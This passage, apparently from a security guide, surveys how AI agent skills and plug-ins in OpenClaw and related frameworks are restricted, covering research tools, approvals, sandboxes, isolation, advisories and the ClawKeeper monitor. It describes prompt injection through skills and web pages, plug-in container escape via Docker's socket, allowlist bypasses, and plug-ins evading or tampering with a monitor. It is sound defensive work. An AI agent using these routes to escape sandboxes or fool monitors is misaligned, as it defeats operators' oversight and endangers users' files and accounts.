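1. It maps the skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions and picks out those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
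2. It writes requests that should lead the agent to each of these actions.
3. It runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.
4. It rewrites the skill so that the agent performs an over-privileged action only when the user's request calls for it.

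The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which had over-privileged actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the others. It then rewrote the 95, which reduced the combinations of action and task in which the agent took an over-privileged action from 472 to 54, or by 88.6%. SkillScope did not detect another 35 combinations. If those stayed as they were, the reduction across all the known cases was about 82%.

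All 249 legitimate tasks still worked after SkillScope's rewrite, compared with only 144 when the researchers simply deleted the over-privileged actions. This may somewhat overstate how well the rewrite preserves legitimate uses, because SkillScope appears to have generated the same tasks and used them to work out its conditions. Requests it didn't anticipate could be harder to handle.

A bigger weakness is that SkillScope writes its conditions into SKILL.md, so the model still decides whether a request meets them. Wu and colleagues report that some conditions failed because the agent missed them in the surrounding text. Malicious text from a web page or email could also cause the model to treat a condition as met. SkillScope is therefore better suited to restricting carelessly written skills than to containing an attacker. Adding a check outside the model would be safer, but that check would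 need reliable information about what the user asked for.

SkillScope also found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills collected from ClawHub and skillsmp, or just under 10%. Pandey and colleagues found at least one powerful capability in a much larger share of listings, 70%. The two studies used different samples and methods, but the gap makes sense because skills often need powerful access to do their tasks.

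### Learning permissions from a skill's text

Writing a new manifest for every task would be tedious, so it would help if an agent could do it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) trains a main agent to set permissions for subagents, which are separate agents that it assigns to parts of a job. The main agent chooses which tools and files each subagent can access.

The training material comes from skills, because their instructions often indicate what each step requires. A model turns each skill into a practice task and a step-by-step procedure that lists the files and tools for each step. A teacher agent follows the procedure, delegates some steps to subagents and sets their permissions. Another model call checks the result. The researchers kept 2,871 of 4,413 examples and removed the procedures before training, so the new agent had to learn to infer permissions from the task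 alone.

Two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 were tested on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark of how well models manage subagents. Precision here is the share of the access granted by the main agent that was necessary.

| Model | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 59.9% → 73.3% | 35.4% → 59.5% | 45.0% → 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% → 57.3% | 21.7% → 43.9% | 38.8% → 45.0% |

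In one task, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave the subagent the whole image folder and three tools for reading and searching files. The trained model gave it the two images, one file describing them and one tool for reading.

Narrower permissions didn't reduce the overall completion rate, but some of the improvement came from additional training in general. Without the step-by-step procedures, the larger model still completed 53.5% of tasks, but its file precision was only 38.3%. The procedures seem to have mattered much more for permissions than for task completion.

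The study includes no attacks, so it doesn't show how many this approach would stop. A skill's text can also be a misleading guide to what the task needs. If the invoice sorter's instructions include emailing every invoice to a stranger, an agent that takes them at face value will conclude that the task requires email. The method is promising for reducing unnecessary access, but someone still has to decide whether a step belongs in the task.

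### ClosureBound and permissions that outlive a change

A suitable permission can also become unsafe later. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a skill for paying invoices. The user allows version 1.3 to make one payment to one supplier. The skill relies on a helper skill for bank transfers, and the helper then updates itself to a version that contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient. The payment skill's own folder and signature haven't changed, so a system that checks only those would still accept the user's permission.

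Zhu and Wang's design, ClosureBound, ties each permission to the skill and its dependencies, including helper skills, software packages, models and online services. It computes a single digest of them all and records what the user has authorised, such as the recipient and the maximum amount. Immediately before a payment, ClosureBound identifies the dependencies again and recomputes the digest. If anything relevant has changed, it refuses the payment or asks for new permission. It applies the same limits however the agent tries to pay, so switching from a payment tool to a browser shouldn't get around them.

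Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, 32 unsafe and eight harmless, and ClosureBound made the right decision in all of them. A simpler version that checked only the main skill let 26 unsafe actions through, and one that checked every dependency, but only when the skill loaded, let 20 through. These comparisons show why each check is included, but the results aren't detection rates, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the program, and the tests involved no language model or live service.

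ClosureBound requires a complete list of dependencies, which would be hard to get from today's skills. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from Anthropic and OpenAI repositories. Of the 526 with files other than SKILL.md, only 21 named all of those files in their instructions. In another count, 67 skills had links to files outside their own folders, and none of the 549 had a field listing its dependencies.

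Online services are harder still, because an operator can change what runs behind an address without changing the address. ClosureBound can require proof of which version is running, but many services don't offer any, so it would have to refuse the action or accept weaker evidence. The linked page in AIR's demonstration is simpler, since ClosureBound could in principle include the page's contents in the digest and detect the edit. But an honest author's correction to the page would also trigger a new permission request. Frequent requests would bring back the approval fatigue described earlier, and Zhu and Wang suggest reducing them by letting a policy approve certain updates in advance.

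### What released frameworks have adopted

None of these four papers reports that a released framework has adopted its design, but some of the necessary parts are already available. Anthropic says Claude Code users can control tools through permission rules, hooks and a separate tool list for each subagent. SkillGuard works entirely through hooks, so an operator could add it to Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI without modifying the agent. The operator would still need a trustworthy manifest for each skill.

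Standards are developing more slowly. Zhu and Wang describe OpenAPM, a Microsoft working draft that covers dependencies, exact versions and rules at installation, but not what happens while an agent runs.

OpenClaw operators can get some of the benefit now by restricting tools for a whole agent. The freelancer could set up a separate agent for invoices, with a tool that can read email but not send it, file access limited to the invoice folder, and no general shell. Every skill on that agent would share those limits, so this works best if the agent has only one job. The freelancer would also have to choose a version of the sorter that doesn't need the shell, or find a safe way to run its script.

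## Approvals, sandboxes and isolation on the host

Removing tools that an agent doesn't need does not limit how it uses the rest. OpenClaw can ask a person before running a command, or run the agent's tools in a container. The operator can also run the whole Gateway under a separate account or on a separate machine. Approvals and tool sandboxes act on the agent's tool calls, so they restrict skills but not native plug-ins, which can only be restricted by isolating the Gateway itself.

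OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* distinguishes three settings that operators easily confuse. Tool policy determines which tools the agent has, and the sandbox settings determine where those tools run. Elevated mode is an exception that lets shell commands run outside the sandbox.

### Command approvals

OpenClaw has five modes for commands on the host. It can block them all, run only those on an allowlist, ask about any that aren't on the list, have a model review those before asking, or run everything. It runs everything by default, because its developers consider constant prompts too disruptive for a personal assistant. An operator can set one policy in OpenClaw's configuration and another on the machine that runs the commands, and the stricter one applies.

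Suppose the freelancer has chosen to be asked before commands run, and the invoice skill tells the agent to run its text-extraction script. OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact command, its arguments and its working folder, so the agent can't get approval for one command and then run another. OpenClaw also tries to identify the script file, and refuses to run it if it changes after approval. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to check, it doesn't let the freelancer approve the command.

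These checks stop the script from being swapped after approval, but they can't make it safe. It may load other code that OpenClaw hasn't examined, and it can change any file that its account or sandbox allows. The freelancer may not be able to tell much about what the script does from the command they approved.

An operator can write an allowlist entry that permits Python to run only one named script, but if the list also has a general entry for Python, a command that fails the narrow entry can still match the general one. A separate, stricter setting makes OpenClaw ask for approval before running code written directly into a command, even when the program that would run it is on the list.

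According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, each session can now have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can choose full access. Existing sessions without such a setting keep the earlier rules, so upgrading doesn't tighten them. Operators can also give a recurring job a standing approval for an exact command, see how often the job has used the approval, and revoke it before the next run. This would suit the freelancer's overnight invoice run, which previously had to either stop at an unlisted command or have broader permission than it needed.

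Approvals apply to a skill because it needs the agent to call the shell. A native plug-in can start a program without approval. Even for skills, OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent and recommends sandboxing and host isolation where a strong boundary is needed.

### The sandbox for the agent's tools

According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, when the operator turns on the sandbox, the agent's shell commands and file operations run in a container while the Gateway stays on the host. Docker provides the container unless the operator chooses another system. By default, the container has no network connection and doesn't inherit the Gateway's environment variables. A malicious script in the invoice skill therefore couldn't contact its author's server from the container or read API keys from those variables.

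The same restrictions break many legitimate skills. The default container includes Python but not Node, so a skill that needs Node fails. Installing more software inside the container requires network access, a writable file system and root permissions, so the operator has to give up some protection or build a suitable container in advance. The operator also has to pass in any API key a skill needs. By default, all of an agent's sessions share one container, so scripts from the agent's other skills can also access that key.

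An operator can also wrongly believe that the sandbox covers their main session. One mode sandboxes every session. Another, called "non-main", sandboxes group chats and channels but leaves the operator's main session on the host. OpenClaw's shortest example of enabling sandboxing uses "non-main", so a freelancer who copied it and then asked for sorted invoices in the main chat would run the stranger's script outside the sandbox. OpenClaw has a command that shows which settings apply, which is worth running before relying on them.

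An agent may still be able to send data after its container's network is cut off. OpenClaw sends chat messages through channel plug-ins, which run in the Gateway, so the messaging tool still works. Preventing a skill from misusing that tool requires restricting the tool or limiting who it can message.

OpenClaw can also run the tools on another machine, either over SSH (a standard way to log in to a remote computer) or in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox system. OpenShell's default "mirror" mode copies the agent's working folder into the sandbox before each command and copies the result back afterwards. The freelancer finds the sorted invoices in the usual folder, but OpenClaw also copies back any damage the script did to them. In "remote" mode, OpenClaw doesn't copy changes back, so the originals are safer, but the freelancer has to fetch the results.

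### Native plug-ins outside the tool sandbox

The tool sandbox doesn't confine native plug-ins because they run in the Gateway process, which OpenClaw lists as unsandboxed. If the invoice sorter is a plug-in, its hourly background service runs on the host even when every agent session is in a container. Its sorting tool also runs there, although the model calls it like any other tool. The SafeClawArena results are consistent with this, since every plug-in attack succeeded on NemoClaw even though it runs the Gateway and the agent's tools under separate accounts.

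A malicious plug-in may also be able to weaken the sandbox that confines skills. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw, fixed in February 2026, in which OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them. Anything able to change those settings, including a plug-in, could have given the container access to sensitive parts of the host. OpenClaw now rejects dangerous settings, but plug-ins run in the same process as the code that checks them.

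Running the whole Gateway in a container confines its plug-ins, but this is hard to combine with Docker sandboxes for the tools. OpenClaw creates those sandboxes through Docker's control socket, the connection programs use to send Docker commands. A program with access to the socket can start new containers with broad rights and open the host's files from them. If the operator gives a containerised Gateway this access, its plug-ins get it too and can use it to escape the Gateway's container. An operator who is mainly worried about plug-ins is better off confining the Gateway without giving it the socket, or using a separate machine.

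### Separate Gateways, accounts and machines

OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways for anything an operator can't trust. These can restrict both skills and plug-ins, but every way of setting them up leaves something shared.

A second Gateway under the same account provides the least isolation. It stops a skill on the invoice agent from using OpenClaw's session tools to read the family agent's conversations. But both Gateways' files belong to one account, so a plug-in, or a skill with an unsandboxed shell, can open either Gateway's files directly. OpenClaw advises operators to treat anyone who can modify a Gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. A plug-in on either Gateway can modify both configurations, so by that standard it has to be trusted like an operator of both.

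With separate accounts, the operating system blocks such access as long as the files are private to their owner. The freelancer then has to share the invoice folder between the accounts or copy files across. The accounts still share a machine and network, so the plug-in may reach local services that accept connections from any program on the computer. A flaw in the operating system could also let the plug-in bypass the separation between accounts.

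A separate machine protects the freelancer's main computer best, but it doesn't protect online accounts connected to the agent. If the machine stores the password to the freelancer's only mailbox, a malicious plug-in can still use that mailbox. Isolation works best with a dedicated mailbox that receives only invoices, or a credential that can read mail but not send it. Isolation also makes the agent less useful for open-ended tasks like finding the iPad receipt.

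### The 470 advisories

Researchers have found many faults in these controls. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 77 concerned the policy on which commands may run and 39 concerned the container boundary, compared with 28 for the distribution of plug-ins and skills. The two largest groups were the Gateway's network interface (121) and the messaging adapters (119). The container flaws were often serious, with two rated critical and 14 high.

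Some of the command-policy flaws let disguised commands past the allowlist because OpenClaw checked the text of each command, and the shell could interpret that text differently.

The analysis traces many of the flaws to one design problem. OpenClaw checked trust separately in each layer, and often in each place where a layer handled a request. No component had information about the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the host. Each layer tended to treat its input as coming from a cooperative source, perhaps because another layer had already checked it.

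The messaging adapters are the clearest case. Fifteen adapters each had their own code for recognising permitted senders, and 13 advisories describe the same mistake in that code. The adapters accepted a display name or username, which its owner could change, instead of the permanent identifier the messaging service assigned. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13.

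Separate checks can also let moderate flaws combine into a severe one. The researchers linked three flaws, each rated moderate or high, into a route from a tool call to control of the host. One part of OpenClaw accepted a connection address it should have rejected, which caused another to disclose an access token, and a third let the holder of that token rewrite the rules on approved commands. OpenClaw has fixed all three, but fixing each layer doesn't ensure that the next feature will apply the same rule. The researchers therefore propose one check that covers both who started a request and everything being requested.

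For add-ons, such a check would have to detect when a request began with a stranger's skill. OpenClaw took a small step towards this after an advisory reported that messages from one agent to another looked like the user's own. It began recording where these messages came from and showing the model a short label. The model might ignore the label, but OpenClaw's other components can also read the record. Suwansathit and colleagues want similar records for everything the model reads, including skill files, so that permission to use a tool can depend on them.

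Advisory counts depend heavily on how many people are looking, so the command policy, with 77 advisories, is not necessarily nearly three times as dangerous as plug-in and skill distribution, with 28. Researchers filed about four advisories a day up to 16 February, more than 12 a day for the rest of that month, and about five a day from March to mid-April. Changes in the quality of OpenClaw's code can't explain a jump that lasted only 12 days. A single team can also have a large effect on the total. AISLE, a security company, filed 15 of the first 73 advisories after examining the code with its own AI system for a couple of weeks.

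The categories also leave out most harmful add-ons, because these don't need a flaw in OpenClaw to work. A registry could hold hundreds of malicious skills without adding to the 28 advisories. Updating OpenClaw protects users from flaws that have been fixed, but a malicious skill can still work on the newest version.

### The Trail of Bits review

Trail of Bits later reviewed OpenClaw and found problems much like those in the spring advisories. The review was part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find flaws in important open-source software. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week. AI models do much of the searching, but they also report plausible flaws that don't exist, so people have to check the results.

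ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, gives the outcome as of September. Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. Version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support release 2026.7.33 fixed all those that needed action.

The most important lesson for add-ons is that restrictions can get lost during a request with several steps. Suppose the freelancer allows the invoice agent only to read files, and the agent passes part of the job to a subagent or schedules it for the night. If OpenClaw doesn't pass on the restriction, the later step can change files that the original request could not. A malicious skill could exploit this with just an instruction to delegate the work.

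Trail of Bits found related problems in which OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another, or used several internal names for the same thing. Long-running tasks were also a concern, because OpenClaw has to enforce the withdrawal of a permission even after a task has started. The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.8.1 list changes that address such problems. For example, scheduled and delegated work now keeps the policy it started with, and a ban on a tool applies under all of the tool's names.

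The lack of critical findings is encouraging, but fixing all 24 vulnerabilities would not remove native plug-ins' full access, which OpenClaw doesn't consider a vulnerability.

### Isolation in other open-source agents

Other projects put the boundary in a different place, and some of them confine more than the agent's tools.

NanoClaw runs each agent, including its shell commands and file operations, in its own Docker container. NanoClaw's *Security model* starts from the assumption that prompt injection will eventually succeed, so the design is meant to leave a compromised agent with nothing to steal and no way to send data out. A trusted process on the host routes messages, starts the containers and controls which folders they can open.

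OneCLI's *NanoClaw* describes how the agent can use an account without holding its password or key. OneCLI, a separate open-source gateway, adds the credentials to the agent's requests outside the container. A malicious skill can't copy the credentials because they are never in the container. It may still be able to use the account while the agent is running, within the limits of OneCLI's policies. For example, if the agent can send email for the user, the skill may be able to make it send other messages.

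NanoClaw lets the agent use extra folders only if the operator has listed them in a file that no container can reach. It also blocks access to common locations for keys and passwords. The freelancer would have to add the invoice folder to the list of allowed folders before the sorter could work there.

NanoClaw restricts network access less. It has an optional lockdown that forces all of an agent's traffic through the gateway, and it won't start the agent if it can't set this up. But the lockdown is off by default because it breaks tools that can't work through this kind of gateway. Without it, a malicious script could still send the freelancer's invoices to an outside server.

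IronClaw isolates each untrusted tool by running it as WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that can reach the outside world only through functions the host provides. A new tool has no access by default. Its developer declares the access it needs in a file, and IronClaw blocks web requests to any address that isn't approved. IronClaw also adds passwords and keys outside the tool's code and scans traffic in both directions for leaked secrets.

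This is close to the enforced permission manifest described in the previous section. If IronClaw had an invoice tool with access only to the mail provider's address, even malicious code in the tool couldn't contact another server, though it could still misuse the mailbox. IronClaw also trusts some things, including the local user and the addresses of MCP servers that the operator has configured. A hostile MCP server would be outside the WebAssembly sandbox.

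Developers do most of the extra work. IronClaw provides instructions for writing a tool in Rust, compiling it to WebAssembly and declaring its capabilities. An OpenClaw plug-in written for Node would need substantial rework to become one of these tools, and a skill's Python script couldn't run as one unchanged. The freelancer would probably find fewer ready-made add-ons, or have to pay someone to convert one.

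OpenClaw can run only the agent's tools in OpenShell, or it can run entirely inside OpenShell, as it does in NemoClaw. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH*, OpenShell combines containers with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can open. The agent runs under an account without root permissions and can write only to a working folder, temporary storage and a device that discards whatever it receives. The agent can't change these limits once the sandbox exists. Because the Gateway also runs inside the sandbox, the limits should restrict native plug-ins too.

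The plug-in attacks that succeeded on NemoClaw don't contradict this, because SafeClawArena counted an attack as successful if the malicious code ran and didn't measure how much damage outside the sandbox NemoClaw would have prevented. A sandbox around all of OpenClaw can protect the freelancer's other documents while leaving the Gateway's own keys and conversations open to a plug-in. The drawback is that the agent can't write to the freelancer's usual folders, so invoices have to be moved in and out of the sandbox.

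The network gateway clawpatrol records the network access a plug-in requests when the operator first installs it and blocks any update that requests more. This would help if a criminal bought an invoice plug-in from an honest author and added a new network destination, but not if the plug-in was malicious from the start, because clawpatrol accepts the first request without prompting the operator. Some legitimate plug-ins need full access to the host, for example to run other command-line tools. Approving that access removes the sandbox, and each update requires a new approval.

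### Monitoring with ClawKeeper

A monitor watches what the agent does and tries to interrupt it before it causes harm. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three forms of protection for OpenClaw. The first is a skill that gives the agent written safety rules. The second is a native plug-in that checks settings, records activity and detects changes to important files. The third, called the Watcher, is a separate OpenClaw agent that only supervises the one working for the user.

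While the main agent works, plug-ins inside it send the Watcher a live record of its messages and tool calls. If the Watcher detects that the agent is heading towards something dangerous, it signals the agent to pause and ask the user. Because the Watcher runs separately, a malicious instruction to the main agent can't uninstall it. The safety skill is much weaker because an attacker might tell the agent to ignore or delete it.

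The researchers tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, using the model GLM-5. Two people judged each result. ClawKeeper blocked 123 of the attacks, with a rate of 85% to 90% in every category. It blocked 18 of the 20 attacks that involved installing a malicious skill, compared with 12 for the best of the other tools tested. In another test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it learned from 100 new attacks.

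These results are promising but come from a small test that the developers wrote themselves. With 20 attacks in a category, one more failure lowers that category's score by five percentage points. All 140 cases were attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt ordinary work. If it paused the agent too often, users might approve its warnings as routinely as they approve other prompts. The rest of the evaluation consists of worked examples, such as ClawKeeper decoding a disguised command and refusing to run it, which show that a feature can work but not how reliably.

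A native plug-in is also harder to monitor than a skill. The Watcher depends on records from plug-ins in the main agent's Gateway, and a malicious plug-in runs in the same process. It could steal files without making a tool call that the Watcher could detect, and it might interfere with the records. Monitoring from outside the Gateway, for example by the operating system, would be more reliable.

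Running the Watcher on the same computer takes about as many resources as running a second OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues offer a cloud version that can supervise many agents at once, but it has to receive their session data, which could include the freelancer's invoices. In either case, the operator has to install more software with access to everything the agent does.

### Controls compared

| Control | Add-ons it restricts | Threat stopped | Threat left | Cost to the user |
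|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist and approvals | Skills | Unlisted commands, and commands or scripts changed after approval | Harmful scripts the user approves, misuse of allowed programs and tools other than the shell | Interruptions, and unattended jobs that stop |
| Container for the agent's tools | Skills | Access to files outside the sandbox, and direct network connections if the network is off | Damage to connected folders, and data sent through the messaging tool | Preparing containers, connecting folders and passing in keys |
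| Container for the whole Gateway | Skills and native plug-ins | Access to the host's other files | Theft of the Gateway's keys and conversations, and misuse of connected accounts | Moving files in and out, and difficulty adding a Docker sandbox for the tools |
| Second Gateway under the same account | Skills, in part | Access to another agent's conversations through session tools | Direct access to the other Gateway's files | A second installation to maintain |
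| Separate operating-system account | Skills and native plug-ins | Access to other accounts' private files | Attacks on local services, and misuse of connected accounts | Sharing or copying files between accounts |
| Separate machine | Skills and native plug-ins | Direct access to files on the main computer | Misuse of connected accounts, and attacks over any shared network | Another machine, and an assistant that can reach less |
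| Credentials held outside the agent's container, as in NanoClaw | Skills and other add-ons in the container | Copying of keys and passwords | Misuse of the accounts while the agent runs | A credential gateway to set up and maintain |
| WebAssembly tools, as in IronClaw | Add-ons that contain code | Access the tool hasn't declared, and connections to unapproved addresses | Misuse of approved access, and hostile MCP servers | Fewer ready-made add-ons, and more work for developers |
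| Separate monitoring agent, as in ClawKeeper | Mainly skills | Dangerous behaviour that the monitor recognises in time | Attacks it misses, and plug-ins that act without tool calls | Extra computing, or session data sent to a remote server |
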